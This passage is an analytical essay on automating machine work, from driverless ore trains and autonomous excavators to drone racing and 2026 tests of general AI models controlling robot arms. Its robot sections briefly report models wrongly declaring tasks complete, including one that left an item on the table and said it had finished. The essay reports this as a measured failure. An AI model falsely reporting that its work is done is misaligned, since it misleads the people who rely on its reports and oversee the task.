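Rio Tinto's ore trains are easier still to control, because the rails steer them and the computer only has to set the speed, but the company still removed the driver in stages. In a 2017 trial, a train covered 100 km with nobody aboard while company staff and the rail regulator's representatives supervised, Mining Technology reported. By the time the regulator approved the autonomous trains in 2018, trains were driving themselves for more than 65% of the distance travelled on the network, but until then drivers stayed aboard to intervene in an emergency, according to iTnews' *Rio Tinto's autonomous trains get regulatory approval*. The first driverless delivery, that July, covered 280 km (Engineering News' *Rio Tinto autonomous train makes first delivery 280 km away*).

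Staff in Perth set the routes for Rio Tinto's driverless trains, which run 1,500 km away. Computers on each train and in Perth then drive it across the desert and over 42 public level crossings, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*. Each train is 2.4 km long and, when loaded, needs so much distance to brake that even an excellent camera would often spot a stalled car too late for the train to stop. Safety depends mostly on keeping the track clear and on equipment that applies the brakes if the train violates operating rules.

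### What a fence is worth

Restricting a machine's task can reduce failures as much as making the machine more capable. The car in the earlier example fails once every 1,000 miles because of 1,000 equally rare kinds of situation. If a fence, a fixed route and a ban on pedestrians prevent 950 of them, the same software fails once every 20,000 miles. At the rate METR found for Tesla's system, a doubling every 20 months, better software would need more than seven years to achieve the same improvement.

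An automated truck in a mine has a map, so it does not need to work out the way, and pickups carry transmitters, so it does not need to recognise them. It also needs much less judgement because it is allowed to stop whenever it detects anything unusual. The mine loses some output when a truck stops on a haul road, whereas a car that stops on a freeway can cause a crash.

This substitute is expensive. Rio Tinto's train programme cost $940 million for a 1,700 km network, according to the mining magazine E&MJ, or about $550,000 per kilometre. That can pay off on a railway that serves 16 mines for decades, but a builder who will leave in three months can't spend nearly that much on preparing a site.

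If better AI helps here, machines should need less restriction, and unattended work should spread from places that are easy to control to places that are hard to control. The dates roughly fit. Caterpillar's first driverless fleet in a quarry started only in late 2024, at Bull Run in Virginia, and has since hauled more than 2 million tons of stone. Building sites came later because people considered them "too variable, too chaotic, too hard to map and predict", according to Caterpillar's chief technology officer, Jaime Mineart (Waldschmidt, 2026, *Caterpillar Previews 5 Autonomous Equipment Lines at CES*). Even there, small machines doing repetitive jobs had the most success for years (Thibault, 2026, *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*).

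Cheaper equipment would produce the same order, though. Quarries tend to be smaller than mines and may own trucks of several makes, and the early systems worked only with their manufacturer's own trucks. Pitts describes a quarry that hauled over 2 million tons with a mix of Caterpillar and Komatsu trucks, all run through one interface from Pronto. A shared interface removes a commercial obstacle without requiring any advance in reasoning.

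### Fields, motorways and runways

Farm tractors could follow a satellite-guided line to within a few centimetres long before anyone let them work alone. The driver stayed mainly to watch for people, animals and blocked implements. In 2022 John Deere introduced a tractor for tilling that uses twelve cameras and a neural network to look for obstacles. The farmer brings it to the field, starts it and leaves, and it does this one job inside a digital boundary. If it stops for something it can't identify, the farmer checks the picture on a phone. The law may require a driver even when the machine can work without one. California's workplace rules, for example, have long called for an operator at the controls of moving farm machinery.

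Driving a lorry on a motorway falls somewhere between driving on a haul road and on a city street in difficulty. There are few pedestrians or junctions, but the lorry shares the road with other people's cars and needs a long distance to stop when fully loaded. The American company Aurora began regular deliveries between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat in spring 2025, at first only by day and in good weather. Within weeks Paccar, which had built the lorries, asked for a person back in the seat, although the software had not got worse. Aurora agreed but said the person would not drive.

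Aircraft are in some ways easier to automate than cars, because the sky is emptier than a road and air traffic controllers already keep aircraft apart, but an aircraft can't stop to wait for help. Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first certified in 2020, takes over a small aircraft when a passenger presses a button or when it detects that the pilot has stopped responding. It chooses an airport based on distance, weather, fuel and runway length, announces itself by radio, lands and stops the engine. It first landed an aircraft in a real emergency in December 2025, near Denver, after a loss of cabin pressure. The two pilots were conscious and left it in control.

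Autoland uses a runway database and satellite positioning, so it doesn't need to interpret a scene. Controllers also temporarily clear other traffic out of the way of an aircraft in distress, which they don't do for routine flights. Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna cargo aircraft with nobody aboard in 2023, but the flight lasted only about twelve minutes and a pilot on the ground supervised it.

### Excavators that learn to dig

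Excavation is more likely to show something new, because an excavator changes the ground it works on and no map can describe the ground it will dig next.

Bedrock Robotics (2026) announced in August that excavators with its equipment were digging by themselves on customers' sites, including a water treatment plant in Nevada and a large earthworks project in Texas. A site manager sets the plan. One machine learning model, trained on "tens of thousands of hours in the field", then handles perception, movement and digging from start to finish. The company had tested the machines on working sites for a year with people supervising.

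Tens of thousands of hours is surprisingly little practice for the model. Bedrock says a person needs five years or more to master an excavator, which is about 10,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000 to 90,000, the model used two to nine times as much practice as a person, whereas Waymo's scaling study used thousands of times as much driving as a teenager gets. Digging may need less data because the excavator can move slowly and rarely meets strangers. But the comparison also assumes that the model digs as well as an expert, which nobody outside the company has shown. The announcement has no figures for output, the number of machines or how often a person had to step in. *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (Obando, 2026) also relies on the company's claims.

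Gravis Robotics' excavators handle unknown ground by adjusting to the soil as they dig, using cameras, lidar and measurements of hydraulic pressure. Power Progress' *Gravis Robotics brings Physical AI to construction* (2026) lists work at Manchester Airport and in quarries. The company relies on plans to locate buried pipes and cables, and a tablet shows the operator where they are. At a trade show in March, an audience volunteer used the tablet to have a 13-ton excavator dig a trench autonomously.

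Claims to be first are hard to compare, partly because "unattended" can mean an empty cab, an empty site or a machine that nobody is watching. MHW Magazine's *Real-X excavator marks major step towards autonomous construction* (2026) reported in June that a Develon autonomous excavator had gone to work on a live site for the first time. Gravis had already described its work at the airport three months earlier.

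The figures are clearer for simpler machines. For 30 days in 2026, a drum roller automated with equipment from Crewline, a four-person company, compacted soil on a 30-acre airport extension in Austin, Texas. According to the contractor, daily downtime fell from six hours to less than one, which nearly doubled the productive hours (Fast Company's *This drum roller doesn't need a driver*). These figures imply that the roller had previously worked only five or six hours a day. As with Rio Tinto's trucks, the reported gain comes from longer working hours, and there is no sign that the roller compacts soil better than one driven by a person.

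These cases show learned systems entering places where fixed routes would not be enough. Thibault (2026) reports in *Caterpillar partners with FieldAI for equipment automation* that even Caterpillar, which began working on autonomy in the 1980s, is now bringing in a startup's software. The systems are specialised for tasks such as digging or rolling, and neither Bedrock nor Gravis credits a general-purpose model. They may owe a good deal to methods developed for language and images, but none of this evidence shows that improving a chatbot would make machines better at digging.

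### Drones against champions

Drone racing separates skill at the controls from general reasoning more cleanly than any of these jobs. The task is to fly a drone through a series of gates as fast as possible. Human pilots do this by remote control, wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera.

An autonomous drone first beat champion human pilots in 2022. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes how the drone, Swift, raced three champions, two of whom had won world titles. Swift won 15 of 25 races, beating each opponent several times. It took about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, compared with about 220 for the pilots. At 20 m/s, a drone flies 0.8 m in 40 milliseconds and 4.4 m in 220. Swift used its own sensors during races, but the researchers had tuned it beforehand with *motion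 capture*, a set of external cameras that measure exactly where a drone is.

In April 2025, a drone competition in Abu Dhabi allowed no external tracking at any stage. Each drone had one ordinary camera and motion sensors. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, from Delft University of Technology.

Its controller learned entirely in simulation, by reinforcement learning. The simulated drone earned rewards for progress towards the next gate and lost points for crashing or for turning its camera away from the gates. In each run the software changed the drone's thrust, drag, motor delay and other properties, often by as much as half. A controller that can fly all those variants has a good chance of flying the real drone. The network has three layers of 64 neurons and roughly ten thousand weights, about a millionth as many as a mid-sized language model.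 It sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second.

At its top speed of 28 m/s, the drone travelled 31 cm between camera images and less than 6 cm between motor commands. In Park and colleagues' tests, the general-purpose models flew simulated drones at average speeds below 1 m/s.

The Delft drone won all three of its knockout heats against human world champions, but none of its opponents recorded a finishing time against it, and the drone did not record one in the final either. Two of those pilots finished other heats, with a best time of 19.7 seconds. The drone's best time was 16.6 seconds, so it was clearly faster over two laps.

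It was also unreliable. The team trained several controllers, and the faster ones crashed more. The most reliable one took about 23 seconds to fly the course and completed 88.4% of 43 flights. Assuming a constant failure rate, that is a mean time between failures of about three minutes. Many of the crashes happened during development or came from faulty hardware, so a finished product would do better, but the result shows that a machine can be faster than any human and still be far from reliable enough to run unattended.

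### What broke when conditions changed

Simulation predicted how fast the real drone would fly, but not how often it would crash, because the simulator didn't reproduce the errors of the real camera and sensors. In tight turns the motion sensor reached its 16 g limit and gave wildly wrong readings, so the drone lost track of its position and flew into gates. Bahnam and colleagues had the software ignore the sensor at those moments and use a physics-based model of the drone instead. A loose camera cable also picked up interference that corrupted images. The drone could finish the course with half its images corrupted, but crashed when 75% were.

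Some weaknesses came from the system's limited understanding, not its hardware. It finds its position by looking for square gates in known places, so it could fail at a round gate that a human pilot would fly through. In a four-drone race, it flew into a slower drone it was overtaking because it had never learned that other drones exist.

Other races show how much depends on the conditions.

| Race | How the drone knew its position | Drone's best time | Human's best time | Winner |
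|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift, 2022 | Own sensors, tuned with motion capture | 5.11 s (one lap) | 5.19 s | Drone |
| Abu Dhabi, April 2025 | Own sensors only | 16.6 s (two laps) | 19.7 s | Drone |
| Technology Innovation Institute, 2025 | Own sensors only | 5.60 s (one lap) | 5.04 s | Human |
| Zurich, 2026 | Motion capture during the race | 16.1 s (three laps) | 17.1 s | Drone |

The tracks and pilots differ between rows, so only times in the same row are comparable. The third row comes from *On Your Own* by Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025), who also calculated the Swift lap times from published recordings. In their uninstrumented arena, the human pilot's best lap was 10% quicker than the drone's.

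The Abu Dhabi contest returned in January 2026, and this time the human won. Minchan Kim of South Korea beat the Technology Innovation Institute's drone by five heats to four. The institute's team had set the fastest autonomous lap of the event, 12.03 seconds, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that Kim often let the drone lead early and flew cleanly behind it until it made a mistake. In the deciding heat, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, one of the team's researchers, said that unfamiliar lighting could disrupt the camera and that the air from a nearby drone could make theirs lose control. Kim's drone met the same rough air, but he could correct for it. Nine heats are too few to tell which was better.

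Training can prevent some of these failures. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drones against a varied set of opponents, including earlier versions of themselves. Drones that had trained alone chose the same racing line, and in simulated four-drone races they had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate. Those trained against opponents learned to yield, block and stay out of one another's downdraught.

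In five real one-against-one races with the Swiss champion Marvin Schaepper, the trained drone finished every time, while Schaepper completed 53% of the course on average before crashing. He had finished every solo run, but he took more risks when he was behind, whereas the drone kept the same margins whatever its position in the race. But the comparison favoured the drone, because motion capture gave it the exact position and speed of every competitor, while Schaepper had only his goggles. The benefit of training also faded outside the training conditions. In simulated races between eight identical drones, twice the number in training, the average drone completed only 56% of the race.

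A machine can therefore beat the best human operators without anything like general reasoning. This supports automating machine-operated tasks early, but undermines the idea that gains in general AI have to come first. In terms of premise 3, the commands became superhuman while the rest of the system could barely distinguish a gate from its surroundings. *SkyDreamer* (2025) notes that the champion-level systems are still chains of separate, mostly classical components rather than one network that learns everything.

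General AI made one useful contribution, which was to label training images. Bosello and colleagues needed thousands of labelled images to train the small network that spots gates. For the new arena, they labelled only 80 by hand and used them to adapt Grounding DINO, a general vision model that finds objects from a description in words. The adapted model then labelled the gates in the remaining images. It never ran on the drone, so its slowness didn't matter. It reduced the work of moving to a new place, which is the kind of gain that would let machines leave their fenced sites.

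### The rest of the operator's job

Whether anyone buys an automated machine also depends on factors that have little to do with AI, such as how many hours the machine works. Suppose an automation kit costs $100,000 and lasts five years. On a haul truck that gains 700 working hours a year, the kit costs $29 per extra hour. On a small builder's excavator that gains 100 hours a year, it costs $200 per extra hour, and the builder would do better to hire an operator. Installation time also matters, because a contractor could move a kit that installs quickly to a busier machine. Bedrock says it can fit its equipment in a day without permanent changes, and Crewline takes about an hour.

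Sensors need care that a human operator's eyes don't. The camera on the Delft drone pointed in a slightly different direction after every crash or repair. An error of 2 degrees makes a gate 10 m away appear 35 cm from its true position, and the opening is only 1.5 m wide. The team had to fly a slow lap and recalibrate before racing again. On an excavator, dust, vibration and a knock from a passing bucket could cause the same problem every week.

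Liability is simplest where one company owns everything. If a driverless truck hits a pickup in a mine, the mine's owner probably employs both the controller and the pickup's driver. A building site has several contractors, and a motorway is open to the public, which may be why Paccar wanted someone in the driver's seat. A short accident-free record won't reassure an insurer much. By the rule of three, the roller's 30 days are compatible with one accident every ten days.

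Operators also have duties besides controlling the machine. An excavator driver greases the joints, checks the hoses, changes the bucket, refuels and tells colleagues to move out of the way. US rules require the driver of a stopped lorry to put warning triangles on the road within ten minutes, and Aurora went to court for permission to use flashing lights on the cab instead. Large mines can assign these duties to the mechanics and controllers they already employ. One person at Rio Tinto's Perth centre can plan the work of up to eight drills at several mines. Mineart says the quarry's drivers have also moved to managing the fleet.

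A contractor with two excavators has no such staff. If the operator spends five hours of an eight-hour day digging, a system that digs perfectly saves five hours of wages only if the operator can do other useful work in that time. Otherwise the contractor pays for the system as well as the operator's full day.

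## Tasks that require physical adaptation

Outside the cab, an excavator operator greases joints and changes hydraulic hoses, which takes grip, force and touch. The argument for early transfer rests on the assumption that better general AI will help less with such work than with operating the steering and levers. In autumn 2026, several research groups put general-purpose models in direct control of robot arms, which tests that assumption. The models were better at picking things up than the argument suggests, but much worse at jobs that depend on precise contact.

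### What contact adds to control

A driver can see most of what matters for the next steering command, but a robot that touches things also has to deal with properties that a camera can't detect.

A robot arm pushing a plug into a socket on a circuit board might need 20 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water, to click it into place. Two fingers hold the plug, each squeezing with a force *N*. The plug slips if the push exceeds 2*μN*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction between finger and plug. If *μ* is 0.5, each finger has to squeeze with at least 20 newtons. A trace of oil might cut *μ* to 0.2, which raises the required squeeze to 50 newtons, although the plug looks the same. Drivers also meet unknown friction, on ice for example, but friction on most roads stays within a narrow range.

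Stiffness causes a similar problem, because robot arms usually accept position commands rather than force commands. If the commanded position lies a distance *x* beyond the point of contact, the arm pushes with a force of about *kx*, where *k* is the combined stiffness of the arm, the plug and the board. If *k* is 20 newtons per millimetre, a target 1 mm past contact produces the right force, 20 newtons. A target 5 mm past contact produces 100 newtons, which might crack the board. Pressing 5 mm into a cushion with a stiffness of 0.5 newtons per millimetre would produce only 2.5 newtons.

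The plug also has to be aligned closely with the socket. If it has 0.2 mm of free play and must go in 8 mm, it jams at a tilt of more than about 0.2/8 radians, or 1.4 degrees. If an overhead camera covers 64 cm of table with 640 pixels, each pixel spans 1 mm, five times the free play.

The more joints a machine has, the harder it is to choose each movement. If each joint had only three options (turn one way, turn the other way or stay still), an arm with seven joints would have 2,187 possible movements at each step, and a humanoid with 43 joints would have about 3 × 10²⁰.

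A plug keeps its shape, so six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation. A shirt can't be described so briefly because its shape changes as it is handled. Lifting one sleeve drags the rest of the shirt and hides part of it, and where the cloth ends up depends on how it stretches and on the friction between its layers.

### Where the plug can go wrong

The robot first has to get hold of the plug. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang et al., 2026) examined individual actions by GPT-6 Astra on 12 sets of robot tasks. Astra had to state the purpose of every action, and a second instance of Astra judged whether the action had achieved it. Failed grasps were the most common problem on most of the task sets, and three in five of them happened as the gripper closed. The gripper often pinched only an edge of the object or closed beside it. A plug pinched by its edge can swivel between the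 fingers, so it may point in the wrong direction even when the arm is in the right place.

The robot can also lose the plug on the way to the socket. In 9.5% of the grasp failures, Astra continued the lifting or carrying motion after the gripper had lost the object.

After bringing a plug to a socket, a robot has to line the two up. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou et al., 2026) describes simulated attempts at several tasks that require this kind of alignment. Astra brought a charger up to its socket but couldn't align the two. In another attempt, it turned a key before the key was properly in the keyhole.

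The robot then has to push the connector in. When inserting an HDMI connector, Astra also received readings from touch sensors. If the vertical force rose, it treated this as a sign that something was blocking the connector, corrected the position and continued once the force had dropped. It seated the connector after several corrections. Finally, the robot has to detect when it has finished, and a plug that is only halfway in is hard to spot from above.

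### General-purpose models on real and simulated arms

In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on a real robot with two arms and three cameras. For each action, the model output a position, an orientation and a gripper opening for each arm, and ordinary software calculated the joint angles. The six tasks were stacking bowls, storing objects in a safe, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing bottles upright. Some models ran at several settings, for a total of 15 configurations. Each configuration had 20 attempts at every task, with up to 40 actions per attempt.

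The score gives credit for partial progress. For example, putting one of three objects in the safe earns 25%, and closing the lid on all three earns 100%. A stage counted even if the model later undid it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average, 48.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.13 points behind. On most tasks, most attempts ended unfinished. Astra graded all the attempts from video, including its own, but any favouritism can't have been large, since models from two rival companies scored highest.

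When stacking bowls, the stronger models were better than the weaker ones at checking their grip. The bowls were too wide for the gripper, so it had to pinch the thin wall. Its sensor gave about the same reading whether it held the wall or nothing, so the only reliable check was to lift. The five stronger models did this consistently and completed the task in at least 70% of attempts. The other four often let go of bowls they were already holding and completed it in at most 25%. The stronger models made up for the missing sense of touch by thinking of a test, an ability that better general AI ought to provide.

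It didn't help with the bottles. They were so far away that the arms had to stretch almost straight to reach them, which left few workable angles. Across 180 attempts using each model's best configuration, the robot stood up one bottle six times and never stood up two.

*From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, 2026) tested six models on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks, and counted only finished tasks. Each model made ten attempts per task at each of three levels of reasoning effort. Astra completed 44% and Gemini 4 Argon 43%, which is a tie with 100 attempts each. Limits on calls, spending or output cut off 41 of Argon's attempts and three of Astra's.

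Results varied far more between tasks than between the leading models. Across all models and settings, putting two groceries in a basket succeeded 50% to 58% of the time. Putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door succeeded once in 180 attempts, and placing two mugs on the correct plates never succeeded. Models also ended 287 of the 1,800 attempts by wrongly declaring the task complete.

Some of the failures came from the setup. The simulated arm typically moved only about 64% to 72% of the distance the model commanded, and the instructions left this out. A person would also struggle with a crane whose hook stopped a third of the way short, at least until they noticed the pattern.

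### Harder jobs and more joints

In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) set much harder tasks. They chose 25 workplaces for the economic value of the physical work done there and had coding agents build simulations of them, called RoboWorld. One task is to pour 150 ml of wine without leaving drips on the bottle, and another is to copy a drawing of the Golden Gate Bridge onto a whiteboard in four colours. Astra, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 failed all 25 test tasks. The best average score for partial progress was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

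Slow responses can't explain the score of zero, because the simulation pauses while the model decides. The score is partly by design, since Aggarwal and Welleck wanted tasks that current models couldn't solve. They also didn't require anyone to show a robot completing a whole task. The coding agents only had to show that each step was physically possible, sometimes with the help of artificial forces. The score therefore doesn't measure how far the models are from doing ordinary physical work.

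On 25 easier tasks, Opus 5.5 succeeded at eight, Astra at six and Terra at three. The models succeeded less often when the robot had more separate motions to control.

| Robot | Separate motions | Tasks | Astra | Terra | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arms | 8 to 16 | 17 | 29% | 18% | 35% |
| Two arms on a moving base | 20 | 5 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Humanoid | 39 to 43 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 33% |

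The last two rows cover only eight tasks. The 33% comes from a single success, in football, where Opus 5.5 worked out that the humanoid couldn't stay upright and made it kick the ball while falling. The humanoids also had different tasks from the fixed arms, and these may have been harder. RoboWorld allows any robot to attempt any task, so running the same 25 tasks with a fixed arm and then a humanoid would be a better test.

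### What a doubling time of 54 days means

Leet and colleagues also estimated how fast the models were improving by fitting an exponential curve to the scores and release dates of every configuration that set a new record when it came out. From July to October 2026, the score doubled every 53.9 days (95% confidence interval 36.1 to 59.5 days).

That estimate depends heavily on a few models. Argon's lead of 0.13 points is far too small to be sure of. When the researchers resampled their data, the doubling time was about 53 days in the 45% of cases where Argon set a record, and about 42 days in the rest.

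The trend also covers a very short period. The first model came out on 9 July, so even by the end of October there would have been only about two doublings. Two or three well-timed releases could produce such a curve. It could also appear if a company had started training its models on robot recordings during the summer, and outsiders wouldn't know. The trend can't continue for long, because a score of 48% can double only once before it reaches the top of the scale.

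The 54 days aren't comparable with the 20 months that METR found for Tesla's driving system, because METR measured the distance between failures, which has no upper limit, whereas a robot's score can't exceed 100%. A robot that goes from 24% to 48% doubles its score, but the part of the job left undone shrinks only from 76% to 52%. Leet and colleagues also found that the models rarely failed by getting stuck. They mostly ran out of actions or made an error they couldn't undo, such as squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach. Much of the improvement therefore came from doing the same things in fewer moves.

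Speed and cost also improved, though not in the same model. The fastest configuration in July completed 12.4 stages an hour, and by September Astra completed 54.4. Astra cost $4.51 per stage, so at its average rates the four stages of the safe task would take about four and a half minutes and cost $18. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $0.38 per stage but took more than four minutes on each. Argon was the slowest, and sometimes reasoned for so long that a tabletop arm overheated from holding itself up.

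### Knowing where to put the hand

These models may have had little training on robots, so it isn't obvious why they can control an arm at all. In *Embo-Harness*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason by changing one part of Astra's setup at a time. They used 20 simulated tasks from the RoboLab benchmark, with three attempts at each.

Astra seems to be better at choosing where to move than at working out the details of the movement. It succeeded in 20% of attempts when it had to write the joint angles itself, compared with 43% when software could convert a hand position into angles. Its success rate was 40% when it had to write out every intermediate position and 58% when it named a target and let software fill in the path. Sharper images also helped, with success rising from 65% to 83% when the researchers increased the resolution from 224 × 126 pixels to 640 × 360.

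Wu and colleagues conclude that Astra succeeds mainly by working out where the hand should go. With 60 attempts per version, small differences in the results mean little, but these are large. As with the car and the drones, a slow planner directs a fast controller. Engineers long ago solved the geometry of converting a hand position into joint angles, so Astra loses nothing by leaving that step to other software. There is no ready-made solution for ten fingers wrapped around a cup, where the correct joint angles depend on how the cup shifts.

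Astra's aim is still poor. At the best settings, its estimates of an object's position were off by 9.1 cm on average, while the gripper opened only 8.5 cm. A grasp based on the first estimate would therefore usually miss, so Astra has to look again and correct itself.

Du and colleagues measured how often Astra recovers from failed actions. Half of its successful attempts contained at least one failed action. Astra corrected 58% of failed actions by the end of the attempt, and it completed 40% of tasks after one or two failures, compared with 75% when no action failed. It recovered from most failed grasps but only about one in three alignment failures, and having more actions left didn't narrow the gap. Trying again helps little if each try misses by a millimetre and the camera can't show in which direction.

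They also report that only 0.2% of Astra's failed actions were due to choosing the wrong object. But the judge compared each action with Astra's own stated purpose, so if Astra had meant to pick up the wrong can and had done so, the action would have counted as a success. Other models do make such mistakes. In one of Espinola and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 put a ketchup bottle in the basket, left the soup on the table and said the task was complete.

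Since Astra was also the judge, Du and colleagues compared its verdicts on whether 400 actions had succeeded with those of human annotators. The verdicts matched for 79% of the actions. Agreement rose above 90% after the annotators reviewed the disputed cases and mostly accepted Astra's verdicts. People may be inclined to accept a confident explanation, so 79% is the safer estimate.

### Compared with robots trained for the job

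Zhou and colleagues ran Astra on five simulated benchmarks with 164 tasks, making 10 or 20 attempts at each. They compared it with *trained policies*, which are models trained on robot data to output movements.

| Benchmark | What the robot does | Astra | A leading trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | Household tasks with one arm, under changed lighting and camera angles | 83.5% | 85.5% |
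| RoboTwin 2.0 | Tasks for two arms | 76.0% | 66.8% |
| UniVTAC | Insertion and other contact tasks, with touch sensors | 72.5% | 62.9% |
| RoboDojo | A wide mix, from stacking blocks to fastening screws | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| RoboCasa GR1 | Household tasks by a humanoid with fingered hands | 19.0% | 60.5% |

Astra was ahead on three benchmarks and close on a fourth, all of which use grippers that only open and close. It was far behind on the fifth, which uses hands with many joints. There it also trailed π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence with a previously reported score of 37%. This result is better evidence than RoboWorld's that having many joints makes hands harder for general models to control, because it comes from 480 attempts and trained policies could do the same tasks.

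Although it was untrained, Astra had help in these tests. It could consult a demonstration with video frames, written steps and recorded movements. On UniVTAC it also received exact distances to every surface, which a real camera can't supply. On a real two-armed robot, demonstrations greatly improved its results, from 10 of 25 attempts completed without one to 20 of 25 after seeing a single example of a similar task. It placed a block in a bowl every time in both conditions. Without an example, it never picked up a mango that was longer than the gripper's opening and had a peach beside it, but it succeeded in three of five attempts after seeing one.

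Wu and colleagues' comparison on the full RoboLab benchmark of 120 tasks looks even better for general models.

| System | What controls the arm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Embo-Harness | Astra, in the harness that Wu and colleagues built | 83.3% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | Astra, in another harness | 57.1% |
| FLUX 3 Action | A trained policy built on a video-generating model | 42.9% |
| π0.5 | A trained policy from Physical Intelligence | 28.0% |
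| GR00T N1.6 | A trained policy from Nvidia | 7.2% |
| π0 | Physical Intelligence's earlier policy | 5.0% |

Much of the gap may come from the conditions of the comparison. Developers usually train these policies further for each new job, but none of the policies had been trained on these particular tasks. π0.5 dates from April 2025, 17 months before Astra. Wu and colleagues also developed their harness on 20 of the 120 tasks. Its final design lets a trained policy suggest movements for Astra to improve. The comparison doesn't include Google's Gemini Robotics policies, so it doesn't show how they would perform.

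Further training can quickly raise a robot policy's success rate. In RoboWorld, a general model wrote programs that performed two gift-box tasks, using exact information about the simulated scene. Aggarwal and Welleck then trained the specialised policy π0.5 on recordings of those programs, and its success rate rose from 0% to 53%, although it received only camera images and its own joint positions. Here better general AI helps a specialised system without controlling the robot, and the resulting policy is small enough to respond quickly.

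Trained policies are also much faster. On LIBERO-Plus, Astra took nearly eight minutes per attempt, about nine times as long as the trained policies that Zhou and colleagues ran themselves. On RoboDojo, it took 28 minutes.

Real hardware also carries a risk of damage. Zhou and colleagues saw Astra knock over a whole shelf while it was rearranging fruit and vegetables. Leet and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues stopped an earlier series of tests after 33 attempts because Astra kept sending commands that damaged the robot.

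The same model's results can also differ widely between setups. On four real tasks, including stacking blocks and arranging flowers, Astra succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts with Wu and colleagues' initial settings and 15 of 20 with their final ones. Jia and colleagues, whose work Leet and colleagues also describe, let Astra write programs as well as command the arms directly. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight setups, which covered tasks such as assembly and towel folding, but took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

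### Data, touch or intelligence

Researchers disagree about what mainly holds robots back.

One explanation is a shortage of robot data. Language models learned from the text of the internet, but no comparable record exists of how robots should move, so companies such as Physical Intelligence collect recordings and train policies on them. The results from the robot with fingered hands support this explanation, because policies trained on recordings of that robot did three times as well as Astra, which had to reason through every finger movement. The gain from a single demonstration also supports it. However, a lack of robot data can't be the whole explanation, because Astra beat trained policies on three other benchmarks.

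Rodney Brooks argues that today's humanoid robots won't learn dexterity by watching videos of people, because video doesn't record what the fingers feel, and people rely on touch even to light a match.

Zhou and colleagues tested Astra on five contact tasks, with 100 attempts in each condition. Astra succeeded in 14% of attempts with cameras alone and 16% with touch sensors alone. With both, it succeeded in 30% when the touch data came as images and 50% when they came as written force values. Adding written force values to the camera data therefore more than tripled its success rate, without any further training.

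That supports Brooks's view that touch is important but counts against the idea that robots need to learn it from scratch. But a few force readings per finger are a crude substitute for a fingertip, and real sensors, unlike simulated ones, wear out and drift. Astra also received the readings only after each movement. A slipping plug may fall out of the grip within a fraction of a second, so something faster than Astra would have to tighten it.

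Others expect general intelligence to overcome most of these limits. Leet and colleagues suggest that general models may come to match specialised robot policies in performance, speed and cost. Their paper's title refers to *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton argued that general methods which exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on people's specialised knowledge.

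Their experiment is the best evidence for this view. Scores rose sharply within months when only the models changed and the robot, cameras and tasks stayed the same. On the tasks where scores rose, neither the hardware nor the lack of touch can have been what held back the July models. The bottle task is the counterexample, since the arms could barely reach and every model failed.

The main limit therefore seems to depend on the task. A smarter model helps most when the robot still misses the object or grips it in the wrong place. Once the plug is at the socket, the robot needs information about force that its cameras don't provide, and a model can't reason about forces without that data. For fingered hands, recordings of the same hand at work have so far helped more than a model's general ability.

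### Later, slower, or from a lower start?

In 2026, a new model improved at driving and at controlling a robot arm together, which suggests that physical adaptation does not gain from general AI later than driving does. GPT-5.6 Sol drove 6% of the cone course, while Astra finished it. On Leet and colleagues' robot, Sol was among the four weaker models and Astra among the five stronger ones. Anthropic's models improved similarly with the arm in LIBERO-10, where success at high reasoning effort rose from 6% with Claude Opus 5 to 33% with Opus 5.5. At low effort, Opus 5 scored 10% and Opus 5.5 scored 9%, so the gain depended on letting the newer model reason for longer.

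But most of these tasks need only a little physical adaptation. The robot picks up a rigid object with a simple gripper, has plenty of time, and can usually try again. This is more like operating a small crane than freeing a corroded pipe. Across Zhou and colleagues' 164 tasks, Astra's success rate was 73% on those that tested whether it understood the instructions and 36% on those that required precise alignment or contact. The two groups overlap and also differ in other ways, but the gap is consistent with what Du and colleagues found about alignment.

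The result of the comparison depends on the kind of contact. Picking and placing improved as early as driving did. Performance started much lower for precise insertion and for tasks using fingered hands, and nobody has tracked these across enough models to tell whether they are also improving more slowly. The 54-day trend doesn't answer this question, because performance on the bottle task, which came closest to the limits of the hardware, hardly changed.

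Driving is ahead of robotic arm work in unattended operation. Waymo's taxis drive millions of miles a week without a human driver, while Astra's best record on a real arm in Zhou and colleagues' tests was five successes in five attempts, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. But driving's lead comes largely from specialised engineering, so it is weak evidence that driving gains more from general AI.

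## What capability benchmarks do and do not predict

Most of the evidence that newer general models control machines better comes from tests, such as the cone course, the simulated drones and the tabletop robots. Real work differs from these tests in at least five ways, and any one of them can mean that a model with a higher score doesn't do better work.

| Step | In the test | At work |
|---|---|---|
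| Recorded scene to closed loop | The next image comes from a recording | The next image depends on the system's last command |
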